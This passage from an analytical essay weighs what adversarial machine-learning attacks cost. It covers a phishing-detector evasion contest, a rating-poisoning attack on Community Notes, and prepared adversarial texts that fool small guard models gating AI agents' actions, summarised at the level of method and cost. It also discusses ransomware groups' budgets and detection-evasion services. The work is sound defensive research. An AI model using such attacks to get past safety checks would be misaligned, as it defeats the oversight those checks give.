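| 3 (Ryan Reeves) | 608 | 1 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Unknown | Day 17 | Day 42 |

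The Kaspersky pair used far fewer queries, but Reeves took less time. He went down a list of popular websites until he found one, Adobe's home page, that all seven detectors accepted. He then hid each phishing page inside a copy of it, with code that removed the Adobe material when the page loaded.

If everyone worked from the opening day, Reeves spent 12 person-days and the pair spent 84. Apruzzese and colleagues call this an eightfold difference, but it is sevenfold. The pair used 288 fewer queries than Reeves but spent 72 more person-days, or two working hours for each query saved. Counting only from each team's first submission reduces the gap to 15 person-days, or about 25 minutes per query. An attacker would spend that much time in either case only if every query put something valuable at risk.

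The fourth-placed team's automated search probably needed little human effort. If it took two days of work, the team sent 9,374 more queries than Reeves but saved ten days of work, or about 30 seconds of labour for each extra query. That trade would be very good against a detector that answers freely and very bad against a platform that closes accounts. On that assumption, ranking these three by labour would reverse their official order.

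However, nobody recorded the hours worked. The contestants presumably didn't work on the contest full time, and submission dates don't show when they started. Kaspersky says that when its team started, the leader already had a perfect score with 343 queries, a result that appeared only on day 41. Taken literally, this means the pair needed about a day and did less work than Reeves. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt it, because the team had made a submission on day 31, and its next one, seven hours after the 343-query result, contained nine pages that beat every detector. They are probably right, but the comparison between first and third place still depends on a guess about when the pair started.

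The public leaderboard also shaped what the teams did. From day 12 everyone knew that winning would take fewer than 608 queries. A real phisher with a working page on day 12 would have stopped and used it. Apruzzese and colleagues think that without Reeves's result the runner-up would probably not have got down to 343, and that the Kaspersky pair might have gone ahead with copying the detectors. The winning total of 320 queries therefore shows what people can do when the rules reward using few queries and don't count labour. The contest had no equivalent of c_flagged either, since the detectors returned a score for every page and never locked anyone out.

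Expertise is harder to price than time. The Kaspersky pair develop phishing detectors for a living and used tricks they had seen criminals use, such as hiding a page's contents in Morse code. No one counted the years they spent learning these tricks. Sending more queries didn't make up for a poor idea, since the team in last place sent 110,222 and earned three points. CUJO AI reports that its own testers, who already knew something about how the detectors worked, needed about 5,000 queries and a few days of intense effort for a perfect score.

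### What research papers measure

Apruzzese and colleagues also checked how often researchers consider cost. They searched the 1,549 papers that the four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021 and found 88 about attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Of these, 27% never mentioned cost, 57% measured it in some way, and the rest only discussed it. The share that measured cost rose from under 30% in 2019 to over 60% in the next two years.

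Attack papers typically counted queries, while defence papers reported how much the defence reduced accuracy or speed. Only three papers gave a sum of money, and all three sums were expenses. One attack used a projector to shine patterns on objects, and suitable projectors started at a few hundred dollars. The other two papers added up the fees for querying commercial services, which came to a few dollars. None of the 88 papers measured human labour.

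As a result, the literature offers little direct evidence for premise 3. A paper may report an attack that costs four dollars in fees and leave out the six months that three specialists spent on it. Another may report 50,000 queries, which makes the attack look expensive, even though somebody wrote the script in an afternoon. The evidence is also limited because 63% of the 88 papers ran experiments on images and only 5% on malware, phishing or network intrusion, where criminals actually face detectors.

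Apruzzese and colleagues suggest estimating labour from the time it takes to write an attack's source code, perhaps using the dated records programmers keep of their changes. They call this method imperfect. One problem is that the inventor's labour may be very different from the user's. About half of the 88 papers published their code, and a criminal who downloads it skips much of the work. He must still adapt it to a real target, which might take a day or might be most of the job.

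### An attack priced in dollars

A fuller estimate exists for an attack on Community Notes, the fact-checking system that Selvam and colleagues studied. Users of X write short notes on misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful or not. The system publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. To establish this, it trains a model on all past ratings, which predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

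$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

μ captures how generous users are in general, and i_u captures how generous this user is. The product of f_u and f_n captures how well the user's viewpoint matches the note's, which in practice mostly means political orientation. The remaining support goes into i_n, and the system treats a note as helpful if i_n exceeds about 0.40.

The attack is a form of poisoning. An attacker who controls several accounts first uses them to rate ordinary notes so that the model places some of the accounts on the left and others on the right. All the accounts then rate the target note as helpful, and the model wrongly counts this as agreement across the divide. In simulations on X's public data, fewer than ten ratings were enough to lift up to 10.7% of the notes with below-median scores over the threshold.

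Selvam and his co-authors estimate the cost of manipulating one note as

$$C = c_m + n_v\,n_a\,c_a + n_v\,c_v$$

The attacker has to train a prediction model, open accounts and cast ratings. Training is assumed to cost nothing. Each account costs $3, the monthly price of a prepaid phone number, because X requires a verified number. Each rating costs $0.05, for ten seconds of work at California's minimum wage. An attack with ten ratings, each from a separate account, costs $30.50, of which $30 is for the accounts.

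This estimate is much better than a query count because it shows what the attacker spends money on, but the total is probably too low. X accepts raters only after their accounts are six months old, yet the estimate includes one month of phone service. An attacker who has to keep the numbers for all six months pays $180 for the ten accounts. The estimate also leaves out the ratings that establish the accounts' apparent viewpoints. Each account cast 100 of these in the simulation, so ten accounts would cast 1,000, which adds $50 at the same wage. Including both would bring the total to about $230, with accounts still the largest item.

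If the attacker needs the phone numbers for only one month, though, labour costs more than accounts ($50 against $30). So the claim that accounts are the largest cost holds only if the attacker automates the ratings or pays for the numbers for longer. Automation also takes some work, since none of these systems offers a public API for submitting ratings.

The largest omission is the work of inventing the attack. Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, as the paper discloses. An outsider would have had to work out the method without their help, although X publishes its code and data. Now that the method is public, later attackers can skip most of that work.

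By the same formula, counting only ratings from a random 1% of users would raise the attacker's cost from $30 to $3,000, because the attacker would need a hundred times as many accounts. X has introduced a version of this countermeasure, which checks a note's score against ratings the system itself requested.

### Spreading preparation over many attacks

The $30.50 estimate includes the full cost of ten accounts used on a single note. An attacker who used the same accounts on ten notes would pay about $3.50 per note. Selvam and colleagues point out that X limits such reuse, because a group of accounts that keeps rating the same notes becomes easier to recognise, and one of its safeguards recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters.

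Accountants call this spreading of a one-time expense amortization. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *S1-EC*, apply it to an attack on small, fast models that make routine decisions for AI agents, such as whether to allow an action. Their attack has a preparation stage, in which a language model tries out misleading texts on practice tasks and stores the patterns that work. It then uses the stored patterns to write one text for each new target. They measure cost in the tokens that the attacker's language model processes:

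$$T_{\text{amort}} = T_{\text{on}} + \frac{T_{\text{off}}}{N}$$

T_off is the fixed cost of preparation, T_on the marginal cost of each attack, and N the number of attacks that share the preparation.

Preparation took 339,000 tokens across four sets of test tasks, and each attack then took 687 tokens on average, or 1,091 with preparation included. Two rival methods, which need no preparation and start from scratch on each target, used 1,195 and 1,820.

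Dividing the preparation cost by the tokens saved per attack gives the number of attacks needed to recover that cost. The table uses the lower-cost rival for this comparison.

| Test set | Preparation (tokens) | Tokens per attack | Rival's tokens per attack | Attacks needed to break even | Attacks in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecisionRobust | 113,000 | 954 | 1,896 | 120 | 200 |
| R-Judge | 78,000 | 665 | 836 | 456 | 195 |
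| WildGuardTest | 95,000 | 918 | 1,257 | 280 | 200 |
| InjecAgent | 53,000 | 211 | 790 | 92 | 300 |

On R-Judge and WildGuardTest, the test ended before the prepared attack had saved as many tokens as its preparation used. But an attacker cares about successes, and the prepared attack succeeded in 72% of cases on average, against 28% for this rival. It used fewer tokens per success on all four test sets. On R-Judge, it used about 1,640 per success, including preparation, while the rival used about 1,810.

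Fixed templates, which need no language model and so use no tokens, succeeded in 96% of cases on InjecAgent, compared with 87% for the prepared attack. The templates did much worse on the other three sets.

Token counts, like query counts, omit the labour of designing the attack. They also omit the queries sent to the target model during preparation. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the preparation tokens would cost 34 cents in total, so their price is unlikely to stop anyone.

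The number of attacks that can share the cost of preparation depends on how long the preparation remains useful. When Wang and colleagues tried patterns collected for R-Judge on WildGuardTest, the success rate was 57%, compared with 51% for no preparation and 65% for patterns collected on WildGuardTest itself, so less than half of the benefit carried over. A defender's response can end the benefit altogether. In the invented example from the background section, a $2,000 tool became cheaper than hand editing after about 211 pages. If a security company recognised the tool's output after 150 pages and the phisher had to build a new one, the first tool would have cost more than editing those pages by hand. Berlin's bet matters for cost because, if Sophos really can block a new tool within hours, the attacker has to pay for engineering again and again.

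## Models of the attacker's choice

Whether anyone carries out an attack depends on its cost, what the attacker gains, how often the attack works and what else he could do instead. Since 2004, researchers have combined these quantities into formal rules that predict an attacker's choice, usually to train a detector against it. Most of these rules include the marginal cost of changing each input but leave out the fixed cost of learning how to attack. This omission can change the prediction, because the argument that costly attacks go unused relies heavily on fixed costs.

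### A spammer who pays for every word

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter gives each word a score that reflects how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. It adds up the scores of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The spammer knows every score. He pays W_i to make change i, such as adding a particular word, and gains a fixed amount if a message the filter would have blocked gets through.

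Write "gap" for the amount by which a message exceeds the threshold, and d_i for the amount by which change i lowers its total. The spammer first looks for the cheapest set of changes that closes the gap:

$$\min \sum_i W_i\,\delta_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i d_i\,\delta_i \ge \text{gap}, \qquad \delta_i \in \{0,1\}$$

Here δ_i is 1 if the attacker makes change i and 0 if he doesn't. He leaves the message alone if the total cost of the changes is higher than his gain. In a made-up example, the gain is 20, and each added word costs 1 and narrows the gap by 0.5. The attacker would add the 16 words needed to close a gap of 8, but he would leave a message with a gap of 12 alone because it needs 24 words.

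Dalvi and his co-authors used the same gain of 20 and price of 1 per word in an experiment with 481 spam messages sent to a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary filter missed 94 of them in their original form and all 481 once the spammer could add words. When he could only replace words with synonyms, it missed 408.

They also built a filter that accounts for the spammer's changes. For each innocent-looking message, it checks whether a spammer with these costs would have produced that message by altering one the filter classifies as spam. This filter missed 93 of the messages with added words and 164 of those with synonyms. However, they had given it the spammer's exact costs and gain, and the spammer didn't know he faced such a filter.

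The figure of 20 is an assumed value with no monetary unit. Real spam earns so little per message that a spammer might not pay for even one carefully chosen word. The spammer in the model also learns the filter's scores for free, but in practice obtaining them could be the most expensive part of the attack.

### Searching for the cheapest message that passes

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, drop the assumption that the spammer knows the filter. Their spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it allows, and learns everything else from queries that return only the verdict. He has an ideal message in mind, the one with the best sales pitch, and the cost of any other message x is its weighted distance from that ideal:

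$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,\lvert x_i - x_i^{\text{ideal}}\rvert$$

The weight a_i reflects how much changing feature i hurts the pitch, so the product's name would have a higher weight than most other words. The spammer wants the message that gets through the filter with the least harm to the pitch.

If every changed word counts equally, an attacker can start from a legitimate message and move it towards his ideal spam. He undoes one difference at a time, or replaces two differences with one, and keeps each step that the filter still allows. He stops when no further step works. For linear filters, which add up word scores, Lowd and Meek proved that the final message has at most twice as many differences from the ideal spam as the closest message the filter would allow. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of words. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers*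 later gave similar guarantees for a wider class of detectors.

An attack can require many queries even if the number grows only polynomially with the number of words. Lowd and Meek trained filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and attacked them with word lists of different lengths. Against a filter like Dalvi's, a list of 1,000 common words led to a median of 34 word changes after about 25,000 queries. A list of 23,000 words reduced the median to 23 changes but took about 261,000 queries, or more than 21,000 extra queries for each change saved. A spammer who paid anything noticeable for test messages would have stopped much earlier, but the attacker's cost a(x) doesn't include queries. Lowd and Meek count queries to show that the search is feasible, and point out that a spammer who knows the field would need far fewer.

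Their model also leaves out the spammer's gain, so he never gives up, whatever the cost. Dalvi's spammer can give up, but he learns about the filter at no cost. So neither model can predict how many spammers would find such a search worthwhile.

### Training detectors to make evasion expensive

A defender who knows which features are cheap for an attacker to change can train a detector to rely on the others. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) do this for ensembles of decision trees in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*. A decision tree classifies an item through a series of questions, such as "does this link lead through more than three servers?", and an ensemble combines the answers of many trees.

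An expert first sorts every possible change into one of four classes of cost: negligible, low, medium or high. Increases and decreases get separate classes, because removing a signature from malware is much easier than adding one from Microsoft. A spammer can register a new domain name more cheaply than he can rent a server, so more domains count as low cost and more server addresses as medium. The cheaper the class, the further the training procedure assumes an attacker can move that feature. If x is the current value of the feature, the attacker can choose anything in the interval

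$$[\,x - l,\; x + h\,]$$

where l and h depend on the cost of lowering and raising it.

Ordinary training picks the question that best separates spam from legitimate items. Chen and her co-authors instead assume that the attacker will move any item across the dividing line if its interval allows, and pick the question that does best in the worst case. In their six-item example, the ordinary dividing line classifies all six items correctly without an attack but only four under attack, while the alternative classifies five correctly in both cases.

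In a study of Twitter spam detection, the best model raised the total cost of evasion to 10.6 times that of a model with ordinary training. The researchers tested it against an attacker who had full knowledge of the model and used a solver to find the lowest-cost evasion. They assigned the costs as relative weights, so the result doesn't translate into dollars or show whether spammers would stop. If evasion brought in $30, for example, a cost increase from $1 to $10.60 would still leave a good profit, but an increase from $5 to $53 would cause a loss.

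Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, put cost and gain in the same currency. They study detectors that work on tables of data, such as payment records, and measure each change, such as switching from an Android phone to an iPhone, by what it costs the attacker. If g is the gain from an altered record x* and c the cost of producing it from x, the attacker's utility is

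$$u(x^{*}) = g(x^{*}) - c(x, x^{*})$$

and he attacks only if u is at least τ, the smallest profit he will accept. With τ at zero, this is essentially Dalvi's stopping rule in dollars. When the gain doesn't depend on the alterations, the rule gives every record its own budget of g − τ. A thief who wants at least $50 would spend up to $150 to get a $200 payment past the detector, and up to $1,950 for a $2,000 payment.

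The stopping rule made a large difference in one of their tests, on detectors of automated Twitter accounts. An attacker who ignored cost could evade detection in 87% of cases, averaged over three types of model, but one who spent no more than he stood to gain could do so in only 22%. A budget of $1,000 per account was enough in 80% of cases, so most accounts were affordable to disguise but not worth the cost. The difference was much smaller for fraudulent card payments, at 68% against 56%. The success rate in a research paper can therefore greatly overstate the share of attacks that would pay, but it doesn't always.

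Kireev and colleagues also compared attack routes. Their attacker uses only queries and repeatedly makes the change that most improves the detector's score per dollar. Against a neural network, this simple search succeeded more often and at lower cost than a gradient-based attack. That supports premise 4, that cheaper routes still work, at least for this kind of data. But the gradient-based attack was adapted from a method for images, and gradients are awkward to use when a feature is a card type or an email domain. The attacker also paid nothing for queries, so the reported profits of about $10 to $125 per card payment exclude the cost of finding the weakness. Those profits also rest on estimated prices.

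A defence based only on the attacker's costs can increase the attacker's profit. For home loans, training against an attacker with the same budget for every application barely reduced the losses to a profit-seeking attacker, and in one setting it raised that attacker's average profit. Training with a separate budget for each application worked better, but it requires the defender to estimate the attacker's gains as well as costs. The cost estimate needn't be exact, because protection against an attacker with low costs also works against one with higher costs.

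In *Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks*, Nwokoye, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) apply Kireev's approach to intrusion detectors for internet-connected devices, but they count each changed feature as one unit of cost, so cost is no longer measured in money. They also don't check that the altered traffic would still do what the attacker wants. Raising the budget from 10% of the features to all of them had no effect on accuracy. They explain that the search keeps a change only if that change alone fools the detector, so a larger budget goes unused.

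### When a failed attempt has a price

Some attackers lose more than their effort when they fail. Someone who holds up a printed photograph or wears a mask to fool a face-recognition system may get arrested. Khodabakhsh and Akhtar (2021), in *Unknown Presentation Attack Detection Against Rational Attackers*, write the expected payoff of attack i as

$$u_i = r(1-p_i) - c_f\,p_i - c_i$$

The detector catches attack i with probability p_i. The attacker gains r if the detector misses the attack and loses c_f if he is caught, and he pays c_i either way. He picks the attack with the highest expected payoff among those he can afford, unless not attacking has a higher one.

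In an invented example, an attacker gains $1,000 from success and loses $500 from failure. A printed photo costs $5 and the detector catches it half the time, while a realistic mask costs $600 and the detector catches it 20% of the time. The photo's expected profit is $500 − $250 − $5 = $245. The mask's is $800 − $100 − $600 = $100, so a rational attacker uses the photo.

Khodabakhsh and Akhtar then set c_i to zero for every attack, because measuring costs was outside the scope of their study. With the same numbers, the attacker would now make $250 from the photo and $700 from the mask. He always chooses the attack the detector is least likely to catch, and the defender's task is to get better at detecting that attack. Ignoring costs is a sensible precaution for a defender who knows nothing about them, and the attacker's budget still rules out attacks he can't afford. But the attacker no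 longer has any reason to prefer the cheaper of two affordable attacks, although Khodabakhsh and Akhtar expect low-cost attacks to occur more often.

### A game with a fixed cost

Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, include a fixed cost in the attacker's payoff. Their main interest is how common attacks must be before a robust model is worth its loss of ordinary accuracy, but the game needs a full account of the attacker as well. Suppose he attacks N inputs with a success rate s. With F for fixed cost, c for marginal cost, R for the reward from a success and P for the penalty for a failure, his payoff is

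$$U = -F + N\,\bigl[\,sR - (1-s)P - c\,\bigr]$$

P can stand for a punishment, or for what the defender learns from a failed attempt. The expression in square brackets is positive whenever

$$s > \mu = \frac{c+P}{R+P}$$

Samsinger and colleagues argue that μ is usually close to zero, because few criminals face punishment for failed attacks and the reward far exceeds the cost of computing. They conclude that an attacker with even a slight chance of success will attack as many inputs as possible.

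This seems to contradict the view that attackers leave most methods unused, but it follows from how the game treats F. Samsinger and his co-authors assume that every attack has the same fixed cost, and that the attacker pays it even if he decides not to attack. They reason that he must build an attack to find out how well it works, and that similar attacks need the same surrogate model, hardware and development work. This is reasonable for a choice between two gradient-based attacks, but not for one between training a surrogate and cropping a logo, which differ in cost, and premise 3 depends on that difference. In the version they analyse in detail, the attacker has only one attack, so he can't switch to a cheaper one.

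If the attacker decides before he pays F, each attempt has to recover its share of it. The attack then pays only if

$$s > \frac{c + P + F/N}{R+P}$$

A hypothetical attack has a fixed cost F of $20,000, a cost c of $1 per attempt, a return R of $20 per success and no penalty. Without the fixed cost, the attack is profitable if more than 5% of attempts succeed. Spreading the fixed cost over 5,000 attempts raises this threshold to 25%. With only 1,000 attempts, the threshold is 105%, so the attack can't be profitable.

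The same group extended the game in *On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Merkle, Samsinger and colleagues, 2024), letting both sides choose among any number of options. They ran several variants of four attacks, with different levels of knowledge about the target, and collected 300 data points on accuracy, robustness and the computation required. They found that low-computation attacks that researchers had dismissed as irrelevant in practice were viable choices. One example is a universal perturbation, a single change that fools the model on many inputs, so the attacker can compute it once and reuse it. Another is an attack that runs for only a few optimisation steps on a surrogate model.

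This is good evidence that attackers needn't use the strongest version of an attack. It is weaker evidence for the broader argument, because the measured cost is computing, which is often the smallest expense, and all the options are attacks on the model. Merkle and colleagues also conclude that a rational defender would hide as much as possible about the system. Attackers would then have to spend more to learn about it, though people who test defences warn that designs seldom stay secret.

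In the work-averse model of software exploits, the fixed cost is the deciding factor in when an attacker replaces an old exploit. The model does not address which route an attacker takes against a detector.

### Three routes to the same $20

The payoff formula can compare routes if each has its own fixed cost. In an invented example, a phisher earns $20 for each page that gets past a detector and loses nothing when one fails. He can edit pages by hand, run a search that queries the detector repeatedly for each page, or build a surrogate model and compute gradients on it.

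| Route | Fixed cost | Cost per page | Success rate | Profit per page before fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand edits | $200 | $0.50 | 30% | $5.50 |
| Query search | $3,000 | $5.00 | 60% | $7.00 |
| Surrogate and gradients | $20,000 | $1.00 | 80% | $15.00 |

A phisher who wants the highest net profit should edit by hand up to about 1,867 pages, use the query search from there to 2,125, and use gradients beyond that.

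| Pages | Hand edits | Query search | Surrogate and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $2,550 | $500 | −$12,500 |
| 2,000 | $10,800 | $11,000 | $10,000 |
| 5,000 | $27,300 | $32,000 | $55,000 |

The query search never beats both alternatives by more than about $330. Its weakness is that each page needs a new search, which costs $5. If the detector answered more freely and a search cost $2, the query search would be the best route from about 622 to 3,400 pages. Whether anyone uses this kind of attack can therefore depend on the price of a query.

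A penalty for failure reduces the profit from every attack, but it also makes the more sophisticated attacks relatively more attractive. Suppose each failed page costs the phisher $5, perhaps because he loses a web address or an account. Profit per page falls from $5.50 to $2 for hand edits, which fail most of the time, but only from $15 to $14 for gradients. The phisher would now switch from hand edits to the query search at about 933 pages and to gradients at about 1,889.

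The better choice also depends on success rates that the phisher doesn't know in advance. At 5,000 pages, using gradients is no longer better than editing by hand if it succeeds less than about 52% of the time, rather than the assumed 80%. A phisher who builds the gradient tool risks $20,000 on that estimate, while one who edits by hand can find out how often the edits work by spending $200 and trying a few pages.

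### Ranking by ROI or by net profit

At 5,000 pages, the gradient route costs $25,000 and earns a net profit of $55,000, an ROI of 2.2. Hand edits cost $2,700 and earn a net profit of $27,300, an ROI of about 10. The gradient route earns about twice the profit but less than a quarter as much per dollar spent.

A phisher with only $2,700 can't build the surrogate. Even with $25,000, he might do better by editing more pages. At these prices, $25,000 would pay for 49,600 hand-edited pages, which would earn a profit of $272,600. ROI is the better guide when the attacker has little money and plenty of room to expand the attack.

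But the phisher may not be able to expand, perhaps because he has only enough victims' addresses for 5,000 pages. Hand editing then leaves $22,300 of his $25,000 unused, and his best choice depends on what else he could do with that money. Spending it on the surrogate route raises his profit by $27,700, or $1.24 for each additional dollar. If he has no better use for the money, he should take that route despite its lower ROI. If he could make $2 of profit per dollar by sending scam text messages, he should edit the pages by hand and spend the rest on text messages.

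Time can also be scarce. Suppose the phisher does the work himself, and the dollar costs cover only what he pays others. If editing 5,000 pages by hand takes him 250 hours and building the surrogate takes 1,000, he earns about $109 an hour with hand edits and $55 with gradients. He would choose hand edits if he could earn more than about $37 an hour from other work in the 750 hours he saves, and gradients if he couldn't.

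Between 2,125 and about 58,400 pages, hand edits have the higher ROI but the gradient route has the higher net profit, so the two rankings predict different attacks. Above about 58,400 pages, the rankings agree, because the gradient route's fixed cost is then small enough compared with the running costs that its ROI is also higher. A forecast that attackers won't use gradients is therefore much more likely to be right for criminals with little money than for a well-funded group with a limited list of targets.

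### How long a tool keeps working

So far the phisher could use each method as many times as he liked. If the defender blocks a method after K pages, so that the phisher has to pay its fixed cost again, and m is the profit per page before fixed cost, his average profit per page is

$$m - \frac{F}{K}$$

For the three invented routes, this gives the following results.

| Pages before the defender blocks the method | Hand edits | Query search | Surrogate and gradients |
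|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $5.10 | $1.00 | −$25.00 |
| 2,000 | $5.40 | $5.50 | $5.00 |
| 10,000 | $5.48 | $6.70 | $13.00 |

Fast blocking hardly affects hand edits, because learning a new trick costs only $200. But it makes the gradient route unprofitable, even though that route has the highest success rate. A defender can therefore make an expensive attack unprofitable even if it works the first time.

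K depends on how fast the attacker sends as well as how fast the defender reacts. A phisher who puts up 500 pages a day and has two days before the defender reacts gets 1,000 uses, and at that number the gradient route loses $5 a page. Putting up 5,000 pages a day would give 10,000 uses in the same two days, but the defender would also have more examples to compare and would probably react sooner.

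Lowd and Meek ended their paper by asking whether knowledge that defeats a filter today would be any use after the filter is retrained. Dalvi and colleagues had already simulated a version of this, in which filter and spammer took turns adapting. Words that the spammer added in one round appeared in so much spam that the retrained filter no longer counted them as signs of legitimate mail. The spammer then switched to other words. Because the filter learned only from the latest messages, the first words became useful again in the following round, once they had disappeared from spam. To take away a tool's value, a defender has to keep recognising its output after attackers have stopped using it.

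Blocking also doesn't destroy everything the attacker paid for. If he spent half of the $20,000 on skills and training data that remain useful, a replacement tool costs $10,000. To beat hand edits at $5.50 a page, each replacement has to last about 1,050 pages, compared with about 2,100 if he started from nothing.

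## What attackers earn and spend

In the invented example of three routes past a phishing detector, the gradient route began with a $20,000 tool. Criminals' incomes vary so widely that some earn that much in a day and others earn less than that in a year. Evidence on real budgets comes from leaked internal records, ransom payments traced through Bitcoin's public ledger, prices on criminal markets, and court filings. Most of it concerns ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's files so the attacker can demand money for the key.

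### Conti's income and payroll

In February 2022, a Ukrainian researcher leaked nearly two years of internal messages from Conti, then one of the largest ransomware groups. Gray, Cable and colleagues found 666 Bitcoin addresses in the leak (*Money Over Morals*, 2023). They read the conversation around each address to work out what it was for, then looked up the payments on Bitcoin's public ledger. Addresses used for salaries accounted for $21.9 million, those for reimbursed expenses for $3.8 million, and those for both for $5.4 million.

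Income was harder to measure because Conti mostly dealt with victims outside the leaked chats. The researchers traced payments back from the leaked addresses, looking for ones that were immediately split in round proportions, such as 20% and 80%. This pattern suggests a ransom shared between the group and an affiliate, an outsider who carries out attacks with the group's software. These payments and the ones already known brought Conti's income to $77.9 million, against $31.2 million in expenses.

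Affiliates took much of the income, so the difference is not Conti's profit. If the group had always taken its most common share, 20%, it would have kept only $15.6 million, half of its expenses. Conti must therefore have kept more of some ransoms or received money that the researchers missed. They probably missed a lot, since only 17 of the 32 Conti payment addresses they started from showed a split. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, put Conti's revenue at $180 million in 2021 alone, but Gray and his co-authors point out that the company did not explain how it identified the payments.

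Wages were low, with most employees earning $1,000 to $2,000 a month, according to Krebs on Security (2022), a news site whose author read the chats. One manager, known as Mango, reported a monthly payroll of $146,294 for 81 people. His 16 reverse engineers, who take software apart to see how it works, cost about $1,460 each, and his six researchers about $2,080 each. Mango complained that people were calling a job advertised at $2,000 work for "galley slaves". He said he had replied that some coders earned $5,000 to $10,000, but he was defending the advertisement and had a reason to pick well-paid examples.

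Mango's count of employees rose from 62 on 18 July 2021 to 87 on 30 July. His payroll covered only part of the group. The $21.9 million in salaries averages about $1.1 million a month over the period of the chats, more than seven times what his teams cost. Some of the rest went to senior people, one of whom received at least $1.2 million.

### What Conti spent on avoiding detection

Conti treated evading security products as routine work. According to Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group* (2022), the group employed "crypters", who rewrote malware to look different but do the same thing, and testers, who ran the result against security products. Their manager, who called the work monotonous rather than difficult, told a new tester to repeat the checks about every four hours because Microsoft updated its built-in antivirus program that often.

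The products themselves were cheap for a group of this size. A later Krebs on Security article (2022) reports that Conti budgeted several thousand dollars a month for security and antivirus tools, some of which it used to protect its own computers. It also spent $60,000 to get a licence for Cobalt Strike, a program that companies use to test their defences and criminals use to move through a victim's network. Because the seller checks its customers, Conti paid a legitimate company to buy the licence secretly on its behalf, which doubled the price from $30,000.

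Checks on customers can also stop a purchase altogether. Jones's *Countermeasures and observability key to defending against attackers* describes how Conti tried to buy a Sophos product in 2020 through an invented company in Kyiv. Sophos asked for a video call, and Conti gave up because someone would have had to show their face, a risk that an estimate in dollars would not include. Sophos is describing its own success, but it reports that the leaked chats confirm the failed purchase.

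Lack of money was not always what held Conti back. The group had tens of millions of dollars in income, yet it was losing possible victims over unpaid bills of around $1,000. Krebs on Security found staff pleading several times a week for someone to pay for servers and web addresses. In one case, an employee reported that the group had probably lost control of some infected computers because of an unpaid renewal.

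### Black Basta and LockBit

Another leak, in February 2025, exposed about 200,000 messages from Black Basta, a group that had reportedly extorted more than $100 million. Trellix, a security company, describes Black Basta as a rebrand of Conti, so the two leaks are not independent evidence. Yoshikawa, Kasuya and colleagues (2025), in *Behind Black Basta*, found that members worked, ate and slept in a shared office. They mostly used stolen or weak passwords to break into companies. When they exploited software flaws, they largely preferred known ones with free sample code, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Leaked ransomware chat logs offer unique insights into attack methodologies*.

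One exchange shows how little time the group needed for a mass mailing. On 20 December 2023, a member reported that about 400,000 spam emails had gone out within half an hour, and later reported another 300,000 to the United States. He wanted to stop because few had produced anything. The leader suggested sending 500,000 or 600,000 more "while it's still clean", meaning before anyone blocked the sending computers.

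Leaks usually come from groups successful enough to have made enemies, so they make crime look more profitable than it is. LockBit's leak is a useful exception because it dates from after police seized the group's websites in February 2024. By then, the group had extorted more than $120 million, according to Krebs on Security. That December it opened a new site where anyone could become an affiliate for $777. An intruder published the site's database in May 2025, and Gray, Manatova and colleagues checked it against the Bitcoin ledger in *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*.

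Over about four months, 75 registered users attacked 118 confirmed victims, 18 of whom paid $2.46 million in total. One payment of about $2.1 million made up 86% of the total, and 65 of the 75 users earned nothing. The researchers had to infer the largest payment because the database ended during the negotiation. They found a commission on the ledger and looked for a ransom of the right size and date.

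The other 17 victims paid about $20,000 each. The affiliates' 80% share of those payments alone would be roughly $275,000, or $3,700 per registered user. That is about $850 a month, less than Conti paid most of its employees, although some users never launched an attack and others may have worked for several groups.

Gen Digital's *LockBit business model* counts 19 paying victims and $2.66 million in payments, converting the bitcoins at a later exchange rate. The two counts are close. ITPro's *LockBit data dump reveals a treasure trove of intel* reports that LockBit boasted of earning $100,000 a month from registrations, but the database shows only $10,000 to $11,000 for the whole period.

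Even in LockBit's best years, most affiliates earned nothing. Before the police operation, 80 of 194 affiliates (41%) earned something, compared with 10 of 75 (13%) afterwards, although the first group had about two years to succeed and the second only four months. Gray and colleagues conclude that the share of victims who paid fell from 54% to 11.5%, but this comparison is less reliable because the 54% is doubtful. It is 80 divided by 148, but their table gives 80 as both the number of victims who paid and the number of affiliates who received money, while LockBit's website had listed 1,876 victims. The 54% may well describe affiliates instead.

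### Renting instead of building

Few criminals need to employ testers, because they can buy testing as a service. In May 2025, US, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized AVCheck, a site where criminals tested malware against antivirus products, and three sites that disguised malware. The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* puts the price of such services at $15 to $1,000, depending on the number of tests. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, investigators made undercover purchases to confirm what the sites sold.

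The FBI connected one of the sites to Ryuk, Conti's predecessor, and to at least 37 other investigations. So a group that could afford its own testers used the same service as many smaller criminals.

Attackers can split fixed costs by sharing a service. If a specialist built the $20,000 gradient tool and rented it to 100 phishers, each would need to pay only $200 to cover the cost of building it. The attack may therefore be affordable even if a typical phisher couldn't pay for the tool alone. But defenders may block a widely used tool sooner, and then all 100 customers would need a new one.

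#### Inside a Russian exploit market

Exploits have a similar rental market. In *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk*, Allodi (2018) studied a Russian forum he calls RuMarket. He and two colleagues chose it because it enforced rules against cheating and sold tools that security companies had seen in real attacks. In 2011 they only had to register to get in. After a prominent member was arrested in 2013, the forum expelled everyone who wasn't active. The researchers spent more than six months building a reputation on related forums to get back in.

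Allodi recorded the prices of 38 packages.

| Package | Number | Lowest | Median | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
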